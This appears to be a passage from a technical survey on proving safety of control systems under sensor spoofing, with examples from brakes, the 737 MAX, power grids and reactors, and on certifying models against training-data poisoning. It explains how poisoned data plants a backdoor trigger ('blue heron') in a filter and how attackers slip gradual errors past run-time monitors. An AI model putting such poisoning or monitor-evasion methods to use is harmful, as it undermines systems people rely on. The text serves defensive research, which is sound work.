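According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an attacker can still exploit the gap between the world and a proved system's specification, but not the gap between the specification and the code. For sensors, this is true only if the specification covers the code that turns the raw signal into a reading. If the proof starts from the finished reading, that code is part of the trusted base, and a flaw in it breaks the proof's assumption about the reading in the same way as a forged signal.

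### Replacing a reading with any value

Xiang and colleagues model a sensor attack by changing the system's model in one place. They choose a set of sensors that the attacker controls and replace every step that sets one of those readings with v := *, where the star stands for any number. If the attacker controls only the speed sensor, each control cycle of the car begins with:

v_s := *; d_s := d_p

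The rest of the model stays the same. The attacker cannot change the car's motion directly, but only by misleading the controller.

The star gives a new value in every cycle, and a proof about the attacked model has to cover every sequence of values. The proof therefore covers an attacker who knows everything about the car and plans perfectly, one who sends random numbers, and a sensor that has broken. The engineers don't need to know whether the attacker uses a laser, a magnet or a radio transmitter.

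Modelers have to be careful about tests, because in this notation a run that fails a test doesn't count as a run. If the model contained the test v_s > 0 and no alternative step for other readings, every run with a negative reading would disappear, as if the attacker were unable to send one. A proof could then succeed even though the real controller had no safe response to a negative speed. Xiang and colleagues call such models "only vacuously safe".

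Let P be the original model and P′ the attacked one. P is robustly safe if:

A → [P]G implies A → [P′]G

A system is robustly safe if the safety of P, the system without the attack, implies the safety of P′, the system under attack. The converse is always true, because the attacker can set a sensor reading to any number, including the true one, so every run of P is also a run of P′. A system is therefore robustly safe exactly when P and P′ are both safe or both unsafe.

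The braking car isn't robustly safe against an attack on its speed sensor, because it is safe without the attack but can crash under it. With three speed sensors that vote, it is robustly safe if at most one reading is false. A car with no brakes is trivially robustly safe, because it hits the obstacle even without the attack. Robust safety is useful to a passenger only if there is also evidence that the system is safe without the attack.

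The definition allows this odd case so that engineers can study an attack separately from the rest of the system. For some systems, nobody knows how to prove safety, but someone might still prove that a false reading doesn't affect whether the system is safe. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024), measures robustness only for systems that are safe without the attack. It also limits the size of the error, because the researchers consider arbitrary readings "too coarse and strong" for an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

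### Proving that an attack makes no difference

Xiang and colleagues compare runs of the two models to prove robust safety without first proving safety. For a set of variables H, P and P′ are H-equivalent if, for every run of either model, the other has a run with the same number of cycles and the same values for the variables in H at the start and after every cycle.

Suppose an attacker controls a car's interior temperature sensor. The attacker can make the heating run when the car is already too hot. But if the heating has no effect on driving, the car's speed and distance could be those of an unattacked car. The models of the attacked and unattacked cars are therefore H-equivalent if H contains only speed and distance, but not if it also contains the temperature.

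If H contains every variable that A and G mention, H-equivalence implies robust safety. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that P is safe, and take any run of P′ that starts in a state where A holds.
2. By H-equivalence, P has a run in which the variables in H have the same values at the start and at the end.
3. A mentions only variables in H, so A also holds at the start of the run of P.
4. P is safe, so G holds at the end of that run.
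5. G mentions only variables in H, so G also holds at the end of the run of P′.

Dullien's proof for the password program has a similar structure, since it shows that an attacker who flips a bit gains almost nothing that another attacker couldn't get without the flip.

The same method proves that forged high speeds never make the braking car crash. Suppose the attacker can send any speed that is at least as high as the true one. The right side of the controller's check grows with speed, so if the controller may accelerate with the forged reading, it could also have accelerated with the true one. The controller may always brake, whatever the reading. The original car could therefore have gone through every cycle of the attacked car with the same speed and distance. Since the original car is safe, the attacked car is too.

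A system can be robustly safe without being H-equivalent to its attacked version. Xiang and colleagues give this program as a counterexample:

(b := 1; a := b)*

The star after the brackets means the program repeats the two steps any number of times, including zero. A is the condition a > 0, G is the condition b > 0, and the attacker controls a. The attacked program is (b := 1; a := *)*. The attack never affects b, so it cannot make G false. But after one cycle, a might be 7 in the attacked program, whereas it is always 1 in the original, so the two programs are not H-equivalent when H contains both variables.

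The example needs a small correction because A does not restrict b, which could start at −5. If the program then repeats its steps zero times, G is false without any attack, and the program is robustly safe only in the trivial sense. Adding b > 0 to A makes the original program safe, and the counterexample then works as intended.

H-equivalence fails here because it requires the two programs to agree on the variable a after every cycle, even though G does not depend on a. The five-step proof only requires them to agree on A's variables at the start and G's variables at the end. An attack that breaks H-equivalence is therefore not necessarily sufficient to violate G. For example, it might change a car's speed slightly without ever bringing the car near the obstacle.

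Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to prove H-equivalence. One is to divide the system into parts. If the attacked part always passes the same values to the rest of the system as the original part would, engineers can ignore how the rest works. The other is to put both versions of the system into a single model, with separate copies of the variables that can change. Both versions make the same choices and run for the same lengths of time, and engineers prove that if the variables in H are equal at the start, they are equal after every cycle. This turns a comparison of two systems into a question about one, which the existing prover KeYmaera X can handle.

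### Anti-lock brakes

Xiang and colleagues applied these methods to three systems, starting with anti-lock brakes. These release a wheel that is turning much too slowly for the speed of the car, because it is about to lock and skid. The controller calculates the slip ratio, (v − w)/v, where v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the wheel's rim. If the car is moving at 30 m/s and the rim at 24 m/s, the ratio is 0.2. A locked wheel has a ratio of 1. An attacker who places a thin electromagnetic device near the wheel's sensor can cancel the true signal and inject another. If the sensor then reports 30 m/s for a locked wheel on the same car, the controller calculates a ratio of 0 and does not release the brake.

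Xiang and colleagues prove that a system with three wheel-speed sensors and a majority vote is robustly safe if one sensor gives false readings. They divide the system into parts and only have to examine the vote. They show that the vote always produces the true wheel speed, so the rest of the system behaves as it would without the attack.

Robust safety alone is not very informative here, because the published model is unsafe even without an attack. G requires the wheel to keep turning while the car is moving fast, but A allows the wheel to be stationary at the start, when the car's speed is 100. The model also seems to have its brake commands reversed, since it applies the brake when the slip is above the target. The H-equivalence is more useful because it does not depend on either detail and would still hold if both were corrected.

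### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX pushes the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. In many of these aircraft, it relied on only one of two sensors. In two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

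Current methods cannot prove that such an aircraft is safe, because its flight is so complicated. Xiang and colleagues therefore leave A, G, the flight dynamics and most of MCAS as undefined symbols, and model only how a reading reaches MCAS. The main attraction of robust safety is that it allows this. They then add a version of Boeing's proposed fix, in which the controller compares the two sensors and sends MCAS an angle of 0 if they disagree. They conclude that, when an attacker controls one sensor, the original design is not robustly safe but the new one is.

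The result for the new design holds only if at most one sensor is false in any cycle, which the aircraft model does not enforce. Even without an attack, one of the two sensors in the model can report any angle, and which one can change from cycle to cycle. If the attacker controls the other, both could report 20° when the true angle is 5°, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Replacing one sensor's readings with v := * allows this. The original design also wrongly counts as robustly safe under this model, because MCAS can already receive any angle without an attack, so an attack adds nothing.

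If only one sensor is false, the comparison ensures that MCAS receives either the true angle or 0, never a false high angle like those before the crashes. But the attacker can make the sensors disagree at will, which presumably keeps MCAS from acting. Boeing added MCAS because the new engines tended to push the nose up, which could lead to a stall. The model leaves the flight dynamics undefined, so it can't show whether the aircraft is safe without MCAS.

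### A car with a shared bus

A modern car's electronic units often communicate over a shared set of wires called a bus. In the last case study, one bus carries both acceleration and heating commands, and each message has a label showing which it is. The heating commands are 1 and −1. If the car processed one of them as an acceleration command, an attacker who controlled the cabin temperature sensor could change the car's speed.

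The bus carries only one message per cycle, so a heating command replaces an acceleration command. The model allows this only when the acceleration has not changed since the previous cycle, so the car can keep using the old value. Xiang and colleagues combine the attacked and original cars in a single model and prove in KeYmaera X that their speed, distance and acceleration stay equal for any temperature sensor reading. This result is stronger than robust safety because it rules out any effect on the car's speed, including effects that would never cause a crash.

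The proof assumes that both copies of the car make the same choice between accelerating and braking. This is reasonable if a human driver makes the choice. If software makes it and uses the temperature, the assumption excludes the influence that the engineers wanted to check, so they would need a more detailed model of the software.

The attacker in this model also controls only the sensor, and the labels on messages are always correct. Someone who can send messages on the bus could mislabel a command as an acceleration. Ruchkin and colleagues note that an attacker with access to a car's bus can easily cause failures by forging messages, but they consider such access often unrealistic while the car is moving.

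## How many sensors, how large an error, how long an attack

An attacker with full control of the braking car's only speed sensor can crash it. But many attackers can reach only some of the sensors, can shift a reading only a little before somebody notices, or have only a few seconds. Engineers can sometimes calculate how many sensors such an attacker must control, how large the error must be, or how long the attack must last to violate the specification.

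### Voting

A car with three speed sensors can use the value that at least two of them report. If the true speed is 20 m/s and an attacker makes one sensor report 10, this majority vote still gives 20, but if the attacker makes two sensors report 10, it gives 10. With only two sensors, one reporting 20 and the other 10, the car can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which reading is correct. Outvoting q false sensors therefore takes a total of 2q + 1 sensors.

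Real sensors rarely agree exactly, so a vote might take the middle reading. If the two uncompromised sensors report 19.9 and 20.1, the middle reading stays between those values whatever the third sensor reports. The controller has to tolerate a small error even when the vote works.

Fewer sensors are enough if the specification doesn't require the controller to know the true speed. To guarantee d_p > 0, the controller only has to avoid underestimating its speed and overestimating its distance. Two speed sensors are enough if it always uses the higher reading, because one of them is correct and a reading above the true speed only makes the car brake early. For the same reason, it can use the lower of two distance readings. The attacker can then stop the car by forging one sensor without violating the guarantee. The approach works because braking is always safe in the model. An aircraft has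 no equally safe response when its two angle sensors disagree.

All these counts depend on the assumption that attacking each extra sensor takes extra effort. The same magnet might disrupt three identical sensors, so Xiang and colleagues suggest using sensors that measure speed by different mechanisms.

### Recovering the state when some sensors lie

Sensors that measure different quantities can also check one another, because the laws of motion connect their readings. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, study this for linear systems, which follow equations of this form:

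x(t + 1) = Mx(t) + Nu(t)
y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state, such as the car's distance and speed, u is the controller's commands, and y is the list of sensor readings. M, N and C are fixed tables of numbers that describe the motion and the sensors. The attacker adds a(t), which can take any values but affects at most q sensors.

A system is observable if the readings over enough steps fit only one state. The braking car is observable with only a distance sensor, because the change in distance gives the speed, but not with only a speed sensor, because speed readings don't show where the car started.

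The theorem is that the state can be recovered despite q corrupted sensors exactly when the system stays observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. Three speed sensors meet this condition for the speed with q = 1, since one always remains. Two distance sensors and one speed sensor do not meet it for the car's full state. Suppose the car travels at a steady 20 m/s, starting 60 metres from the obstacle, and the attacker adds 40 metres to every reading of the first distance sensor:

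| Time (seconds) | Distance sensor 1 | Distance sensor 2 | Speed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The car may have started 60 metres away if sensor 1 is false, or 100 metres away if sensor 2 is false. Both explanations involve only one false sensor, so it is impossible to calculate which is correct. If the engineers replaced the speed sensor with a third distance sensor, the car could recover both its distance and its speed, although no sensor would measure the speed directly.

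The number 2q comes from comparing two such explanations. Suppose two different states fit the same readings, each with its own group of at most q false sensors. Any sensor outside both groups is correct in both explanations, so its readings are the same in both states. If the two groups are removed, which takes away at most 2q sensors, the remaining readings cannot distinguish the states.

The converse holds. Suppose that without a certain set of 2q sensors, the others cannot distinguish state x from state x′. The attacker splits the 2q sensors into two groups of q. In state x, the attacker makes the first group report what it would report in x′. In state x′, the attacker makes the second group report what it would report in x. Every sensor then gives the same readings in both cases.

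So nobody can recover the state once the attacker controls half the sensors or more. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relates the condition to coding theory, where a code can correct q errors only if any two valid messages differ in more than 2q places. The factor of two also appears in more general settings. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same condition for a class of nonlinear systems. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves a version for attackers who also falsify commands to motors or brakes, with the number of attacked sensors and the number of falsified commands both doubled.

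The theorem holds whatever values the attacker chooses, but it assumes that the honest sensors have no noise, that the equations describe the motion exactly, and that the attacker cannot switch to a different set of sensors partway through. Checking the condition for 20 sensors, five of them corrupted, would require engineers to consider 184,756 ways of removing ten. The calculation recovers the state from a few steps earlier, so the controller must then work forward to the present using the commands it has sent.

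### False readings that agree with one another

Operators of power grids have long dealt with faulty meters by checking whether the readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show how an attacker can pass this check. They use a simplified linear model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

The unknown state x usually consists of voltage angles at points in the network, z is the list of meter readings, and e is the ordinary error of the meters. H describes how each reading depends on the state. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so the control centre calculates the state that fits them best:

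x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The control centre then compares the actual readings with those expected from x̂. If the size of the difference, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, it concludes that some readings are bad.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds a = Hc to the readings. Putting z + Hc into the formula gives a new estimate of x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels out. The new difference is:

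z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before, so the test gives the same result with the attack as without it, however large c is.

In a small example, three meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the true readings are 10, 4 and 6. An attacker who wants x₂ to appear 5 higher adds 5 to the second reading and subtracts 5 from the third. The readings become 10, 9 and 1, which fit x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 9 exactly. An attacker who controls only the second meter can produce 10, 9 and 6, which fit no state, so the test can detect the attack.

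But the test cannot identify the false meter. The readings 10, 9 and 6 would also fit a true state of x₁ = 15 and x₂ = 9 with the first meter wrong. False readings from any q meters can be detected only if the state is still observable after those q are removed, and corrected only if it is still observable after any 2q are removed. With these three meters, one false reading can be detected but not corrected.

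Even in a large grid with many more meters, an attacker may need to compromise only a few. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test network with 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker needed to compromise only ten of them to shift one chosen state variable by a chosen amount. Each variable directly affects only the meters near it, so the hundreds of uncompromised meters elsewhere provide no evidence about it.

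The attacker needs to know the current layout of the grid, which changes often, and must reach meters that are usually in guarded places. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. None of these obstacles comes from the test itself. If the test's specification were to calculate the best fit and raise an alarm when the measurements differed too much from it, the test would meet that specification throughout the attack.

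### The smallest error that crashes the car

An attacker who can reach a sensor may still have to keep the error small. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, the braking car must not accelerate. With the earlier values for its engine, brakes and control cycle, the controller accepts a reported speed v if:

600 > v² + 14v + 14

This is true for any reported speed from zero to about 18.2 m/s, so an error of 1.8 m/s, or 9%, is enough to permit the fatal acceleration.

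An attacker who can choose the moment needs an even smaller error. With a correct reading of 20 m/s, the controller may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 69.4 metres away. With a false reading of 19.9 m/s, that limit drops to just under 69 metres. If the controller accelerates at 69 metres, one second later the vehicle is travelling at 22 m/s with 48 metres left and needs 48.4 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Smaller errors can also cause a crash if the attacker waits for the right distance, but at a lower speed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that this controller cannot tolerate any sensing error.

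Engineers can remedy this by designing the controller to allow for the error. Suppose they can prove that a reading is never more than 2 m/s from the truth. They add 2 m/s to every reading before the check, so the controller never uses a speed below the true one and tolerates every attack within the bound. If the true speed is 20 m/s and an attacker forges a reading of 18 m/s, the controller calculates with 20 m/s and brakes.

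The extra caution also applies when the reading is correct. With a correct reading of 20 m/s, the car now needs more than 80.6 metres before it may accelerate, instead of 69.4. The correction also stops protecting the car once the error is a little larger than the bound. At 60 metres, a forged reading of 16 m/s is corrected to 18 m/s, and the controller may accelerate again. Engineers therefore need some reason to believe that no attacker can change the reading by more than 2 m/s.

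### Measuring the loss of safety

A yes-or-no answer about whether the guarantee holds under attack doesn't show how close the system came to violating it. In *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Xiang and colleagues propose two ways to measure this. Forward safety is the shortest distance between a state the system can reach and a state that violates the guarantee. Backward safety is the shortest distance between a permitted starting state and one from which a violation is possible. For each measure, robustness is the value under attack divided by the value without an attack.

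They illustrate this with a cooling system that starts at 100 degrees and must stay at or below 105. The controller checks the temperature at least once a minute. If the temperature is above 100, the controller turns on the cooling, and the temperature falls by half a degree per minute. Otherwise, the temperature rises by one degree per minute. It never goes above 101, so the forward safety is 4.

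Now suppose an attacker can change the reading by up to 0.3 degrees. The controller may leave the cooling off at a true temperature of 100.3 degrees, and the temperature can then reach 101.3. Forward safety falls from 4 to 3.7, so forward robustness is 3.7/4, or 0.925. Backward safety does not change, because the system could start as high as 105 degrees without a violation, and an attacker who can hide only 0.3 degrees cannot stop the cooling from turning on at that temperature. Backward robustness is therefore 1.

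A forward safety of zero doesn't show whether the system meets its requirement. If the limit were 101 degrees, the system would just meet "at most 101" and just fail "below 101", but its forward safety would be zero in both cases.

For the car, Xiang and colleagues set the acceleration, the braking rate and the length of the control cycle to 1, and use the controller that adds 2 m/s. If the car starts with enough room, it always stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle, which gives a forward safety of 2. They prove that an attack of up to 1 m/s removes at most 75% of this forward safety.

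The true loss is zero. Under that attack, the controller still accelerates only when the car could stop more than 2.5 metres short, so the smallest distance remains the 2 metres that the starting condition allows. The loss begins when the attacker can shift the reading by about 1.17 m/s, and the whole margin is lost at 2 m/s. The published figure is a correct upper limit, and the researchers note that their method does not always give exact values. But an engineer comparing two designs only by such limits might choose the worse one.

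Backward safety also depends on the choice of units when the starting condition involves several quantities. For one version of the car, its value is √2, which combines a difference of one metre with a difference of one metre per second. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change the relative weight of the two differences, and could change the ratio too.

### When the attack begins

The damage from an error also depends on when it starts. In *Attacking a Feedback Controller*, Tiwari (2015) examined a cruise controller that keeps one car behind another. The controller violates its specification if the gap between the cars falls below zero. The attacker can shift the reading of the rear car's speed by up to a fixed amount, and the front car can brake or accelerate within limits.

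Tiwari used bounded model checking, in which a solver checks whether any run up to a fixed length reaches a violation. The solver treats the starting state, the front car's behaviour and the attacker's values as unknowns and searches for a combination that leads to a violation. If the attack began as soon as the controller took over, the attacker could not cause a crash with a limit of 2.1 m/s, but could cause one within six seconds with a limit of 2.2 m/s.

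If the attacker waited just two seconds, causing a crash in under six seconds required an error of more than 2.6 m/s, because the controller had by then moved the car towards a safer position. The car was therefore most vulnerable just after the controller took over.

The control rule may explain why the thresholds lie in this range. The controller aims for a gap of 10 metres plus one metre for each metre per second of speed. If the sensor reports a speed that is too low by w, this target shrinks by 4w. For two cars at rest, the target reaches zero when w is 2.5 m/s. A smaller error can probably cause a crash only while the car is still settling into position, whereas a larger one can close the gap at any time.

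An attacker might try introducing a small error first to make a later, larger one more effective. This didn't help when the small error was at most 1 m/s, because the controller compensated for it. When the limit was 2 m/s, extending this first stage from two seconds to four shortened the final stage of the attack, but extending it further made the final stage longer again.

These results are preliminary and come from a single controller. The solver checked the cars only every two seconds, so it could have missed a crash between checks. It also searched only runs of limited length, so the failure at 2.1 m/s does not prove that such an attack could never succeed.

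### Finding the shortest attack on a reactor

The same kind of search can show how many readings an attacker has to forge. *SAT-based Synthesis of Spoofing Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Inverso, Bemporad and Tribastone, 2018) presents a method that either constructs an attack or certifies that none exists within stated limits. The method represents the controller and the physical process as a program, with the attacker's changes as unknowns, and translates that program into a formula of true-or-false variables for a solver.

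Their example is a chemical reactor that starts at about 336 kelvin (62°C) and must not reach 420. The controller takes nine temperature readings, one every three minutes, and adjusts the temperature of the liquid around the reactor. If the attacker makes the reactor seem too cold, the controller heats it.

The attacker could add or subtract whole numbers of degrees, with these results:

| Largest change to a reading | Altered readings needed, out of nine |
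|---|---|
| 256 degrees | 3 |
| 128 degrees | 6 |
| 64 degrees | no attack exists, even with all nine |

The solver proved that changing any two readings by up to 256 degrees is not enough for an attack to succeed. Some of these proofs took more than five days to compute and used about 70 gigabytes of memory. The proofs cover only nine readings and whole-number changes, so an attacker with more time or finer control might still succeed with changes of up to 64 degrees.

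Inverso and colleagues confirmed the attacks with changes of up to 256 degrees by simulating the reactor's original equations. But those attacks rely on an unrealistic feature of the model, which limits how cold the surrounding liquid can get but not how hot. In the attack with three forged readings, the first change is −181 degrees, and the controller then calls for liquid at about 1,500°C, which no ordinary cooling system could supply. A realistic upper limit would make the attack slower and might prevent it from succeeding within nine readings.

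They also assume that nothing checks the readings. The first forged reading in that attack is about −119°C, which even a simple range check would reject. We can therefore probably learn little about real reactors from the exact thresholds, although the method could produce better ones with a better model.

### Monitors that check the proof's assumptions

Limits on sensor errors are only useful if something enforces them. One option is a run-time monitor, a program that checks during operation whether a proof's assumptions still seem to hold. In *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, Franchetti, Low and colleagues use a technique called ModelPlex to derive monitors from verified models. The monitor compares each set of sampled values with the previous set and checks whether the verified model allows the change. If the model doesn't allow it, the system switches to a safe action such as braking. A proof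 shows that the monitor's formula matches the model, so the engineers don't have to trust a check written by hand.

A monitor that receives only the compromised sensor's readings cannot check whether they are true. If the forged readings match those an uncompromised sensor would produce in another run the model allows, the monitor receives the same input in both cases. It must then either miss the attack or raise a false alarm in the run without an attack.

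In the braking car, for example, the monitor could catch a speed reading that fell from 20 to 10 m/s within a second, because the brakes can reduce the speed by only 5 m/s in that time. But it would miss the error if the attacker subtracted 10 m/s from every reading from the moment the system started. When the car speeds up from 20 to 22 m/s, the reading rises from 10 to 12 m/s, which is the change the model predicts. The attacker could also increase the error gradually. If the monitor ignores discrepancies of up to 0.1 m/s per cycle as noise, the attacker can build up an error of 2 m/s in 20 cycles.

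A distance sensor that is not under attack makes both attacks much harder to hide. If the distance falls by about 20 metres in a second while the speed sensor reports 10 m/s, no run of the model is consistent with both readings. But the monitor needs two distance readings for this comparison, and it has only one during the first second. At 60 metres, one second of acceleration is enough to make the crash unavoidable, so the controller should not accelerate until the first comparison is complete.

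Franchetti and colleagues use this kind of comparison against GPS spoofing. Their system, which they demonstrated on a ground robot and a car, checks whether the GPS position agrees with the position it calculates from wheel rotation, within the accuracy of the two sensors. An attacker can still shift the GPS position by less than the permitted disagreement, but the controller can allow for an error of that size.

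A similar check could provide the 2 m/s limit that the cautious braking controller needs. Suppose a second speed sensor is accurate to within 1 m/s, and the monitor rejects any reading from the first sensor that differs from the second's by more than 1 m/s. A forged reading that passes is then within 2 m/s of the true speed. The proof no longer has to assume that the first sensor is uncompromised, but it must assume that the attacker cannot compromise the second.

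### Recovery after detection

A car can easily switch to a safe action by braking, but a drone that lands immediately may come down in a dangerous place. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, instead train a controller to continue the mission while one sensor gives false readings. They write the mission's requirements, such as staying above 25 metres, in a logic that can express conditions over time. During training, they reward the controller according to how well it meets each requirement. The controller also learns to use estimates of the vehicle's state reconstructed from earlier data, which reduces the effect of the false readings.

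Their experiments show why recovery needs a specification. In one test, a drone was flying at 30 metres and was not allowed below 25 metres. The researchers attacked its gyroscope, which measures rotation. An older recovery method prevented a crash but let the drone fall to 15 metres and keep flying at that height. That counts as a success if the only requirement is not to crash, but it violates the height limit.

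SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of attacks and prevented violations of the mission's requirements in 87.5%. If both figures cover the same trials, at least 4.6% of the attacks ended in a recovery that still broke a requirement. Dash and colleagues report about half as many successful recoveries for earlier methods. They report similar results for SpecGuard on real vehicles, where it increased the computing load by up to about 15%.

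These percentages are averages over the attacks the researchers tried, whereas a proof would have to cover every attack within the stated limits. This matters because Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the vehicle's hardware and software and can adjust the attack for the greatest effect. Such an attacker would need to find only one attack like the 12.5% that caused a violation.

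## Training data: what can be specified and certified

An attacker has to forge sensor readings while the system is running, but can poison training data long before the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose a company trains an email filter on 10,000 messages, each labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Anyone may contribute messages, and an attacker contributes 100 harmful ones labelled "harmless", all containing the phrase "blue heron". The trained filter works well, except that it lets through harmful messages containing that phrase. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

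Whether this attack violates a specification depends on what the engineers specified. Let D be the training data, M the training algorithm, M(D) the model it produces from D, and M(D)(x) that model's answer to an input x. Three specifications are easy to confuse:

- Correct training: for every D, the training program outputs M(D).
- Stable prediction: for every D′ within a stated limit of D, M(D′)(x) = M(D)(x).
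- Safe model: M(D)(x) is acceptable for every x in a stated set of inputs.

The poisoned filter satisfies the correct-training specification. However, its answer to a harmful message containing the phrase is not stable if D′ may lack any 100 of the examples, because the filter would have blocked that message if it had been trained without the attacker's messages. For the safe-model specification, suppose the engineers require the filter to block every message with a program attached, and prove that the finished filter does so. An attacker then cannot use the phrase to get such a message through, but can still use it to send a fake invoice.

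### Correct training on poisoned data

A proof that a training program is correct covers every data set, including poisoned ones. Poisoning therefore does not violate the specification, and the specification does not cover the resulting harm. The proof does rule out attacks that need a bug in the training program, such as an image file that overflows a buffer when the program reads it.

A related problem is that people who download a model cannot see which data its trainer used. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a record that lets them check. Training consists of many small updates to the model's parameters, each based on a batch of examples. The record works like this:

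1. For each update, a recording program on the trainer's machine stores short fingerprints of the batch and of the model before and after the update.
2. The program then decides at random whether to check the update. If so, it repeats the update from the declared data and compares the results.
3. It links all the entries into a signed chain, so the trainer cannot alter one later without breaking the chain.
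4. Anyone can check the chain and confirm that the finished model belongs to it.

The random choice comes after the fingerprints, so the trainer cannot limit cheating to the updates that will go unchecked. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and repeated 1% of the updates. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer. The system caught almost every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison the model effectively.

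Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If the trainer puts all of it into a single update, checking 1% of updates misses it 99 times out of 100, whereas the same check would miss all of 500 false updates only about 0.7% of the time. A verifier can demand more checks, which takes more work. The fast version of the system also depends on the trainer being unable to forge or modify the recording program, even though that program runs on the trainer's own machine.

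The record is evidence about the trainer's honesty, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is sound. If the declared data includes the 100 messages, the record correctly shows that the company used them. If someone later identifies the messages as poison, the record can show which models learned from them.

### Fifty models and a vote

The simplest certificates for stable predictions come from changing the training method. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote.

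Suppose 50 models vote on a message, 32 for "harmful" and 18 for "harmless". An example that the attacker inserts or deletes belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst, every change turns a vote for "harmful" into one for "harmless", which reduces the lead by two:

| Examples inserted or deleted | Fewest votes for "harmful" | Most votes for "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 18 |
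| 6 | 26 | 24 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 24 | 26 |

Six changes therefore cannot alter the result, and neither can seven if ties go to "harmful". Eight might, but such an attack may not exist, because some of the models may be hard to sway by changing one example. Replacing an example counts as two changes, since the old and new examples may belong to different parts.

The argument requires a rule that assigns each example to a part based on that example alone. If the company assigned messages to the parts in rotation, one new message at the front could move all the later ones to different parts and change all 50 models. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. The argument doesn't depend on a list of known attacks or a theory of how the models learn.

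The certificate would not help against the 100 messages about blue herons. If the rule assigns them to parts at random, they will land in about 43 of the 50 parts. The company could use 1,000 parts, but each model would then learn from only ten messages and would probably be a poor filter.

Levine and Feizi's results show how much this trade-off depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, they could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they could certify at least half against nine inserted images, probably because models need more examples to learn what is in a photograph.

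### Every training set a decision tree might have had

Researchers can also certify a training algorithm as it stands. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, did this for models that classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Their small example has 13 numbers, each white or black:

- white: 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10
- black: 0, 4, 11, 12, 13, 14

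The tree is allowed one test of the form "is the number at most c?", and the algorithm chooses c = 10 because it separates the colours best. Seven of the nine numbers up to 10 are white, so the tree classifies a new number 5 as white with probability 7/9, or 78%.

Now suppose an attacker may have contributed up to two of the 13 examples, and nobody knows which. Leaving out zero, one or two examples gives 92 possible training sets. A computer could train a tree on each of them, but with 1,000 examples and up to ten from the attacker, there are about 10²³ sets, too many to train on one by one.

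Drews and colleagues represent all these sets at once by the pair ⟨T, n⟩, where T is the training set and n is the number of examples that may not belong in it. Their tool, Antidote, then runs the training algorithm on the pair:

1. For each question the tree could ask, it calculates a range that contains the question's score on every possible training set. It keeps every question that might be the best. In the example, c = 10 remains a best choice whichever two numbers are missing.
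2. It keeps the examples that give the same answer as the input. For the number 5, these are the nine numbers up to 10, of which up to two may still be missing.
3. If the tree may ask more questions, it repeats both steps.
4. It calculates the range of each colour's share. The share of white is lowest, at 5/7 or 71%, if two white numbers are missing, and is 100% if both black ones are. White wins in every case, so the prediction is stable.

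The tool saves much work by following only one input's path through the tree, but it loses precision when several questions survive the first step. It can then merge the groups of examples that each question would leave. Merging is fast, but the merged pair also covers many training sets that could never occur. In one case with nine examples, merging raises n from one to five. Keeping the groups separate is slower but lets the tool prove more.

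Both versions were tested on black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, with trees up to three questions deep and up to 64 poisoned examples among 13,007. The version that merges groups proved 15 of 100 test predictions stable, at an average of 0.7 seconds each. The version that keeps them separate proved 52, at an average of 32 seconds each. On greyscale images, with trees two questions deep and again up to 64 poisoned examples, Antidote proved 38 of 100 predictions stable. The other 62 may also be stable, since Antidote can fail to find a proof even when a prediction is stable.

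The limit of 64 covers only examples that the attacker added. If the attacker deleted or relabelled examples, the original training set is not in ⟨T, n⟩, so the proof does not apply to it. The company does not need a clean copy of its data to use the method.

### Bounds that follow the parameters through training

Neural networks are harder to analyse, because each update depends on all the earlier ones. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) complain that defences against poisoning lead to an arms race, as Chlipala does about defences against code injection. They instead calculate, for every parameter, a range that contains each value it could take under any poisoning within the limit. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend this method to more kinds of change to the data.

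A standard update moves the parameters θ a small step against the average gradient:

θ ← θ − α × (average gradient over the batch)

An example's gradient measures how the model's error on that example changes as the parameters change, and α sets the step size. The ranges start with zero width because the attacker cannot affect the starting values. For each batch, the method uses the ranges to find the highest and lowest average gradient that the attacker could cause, then updates the ranges from those two values.

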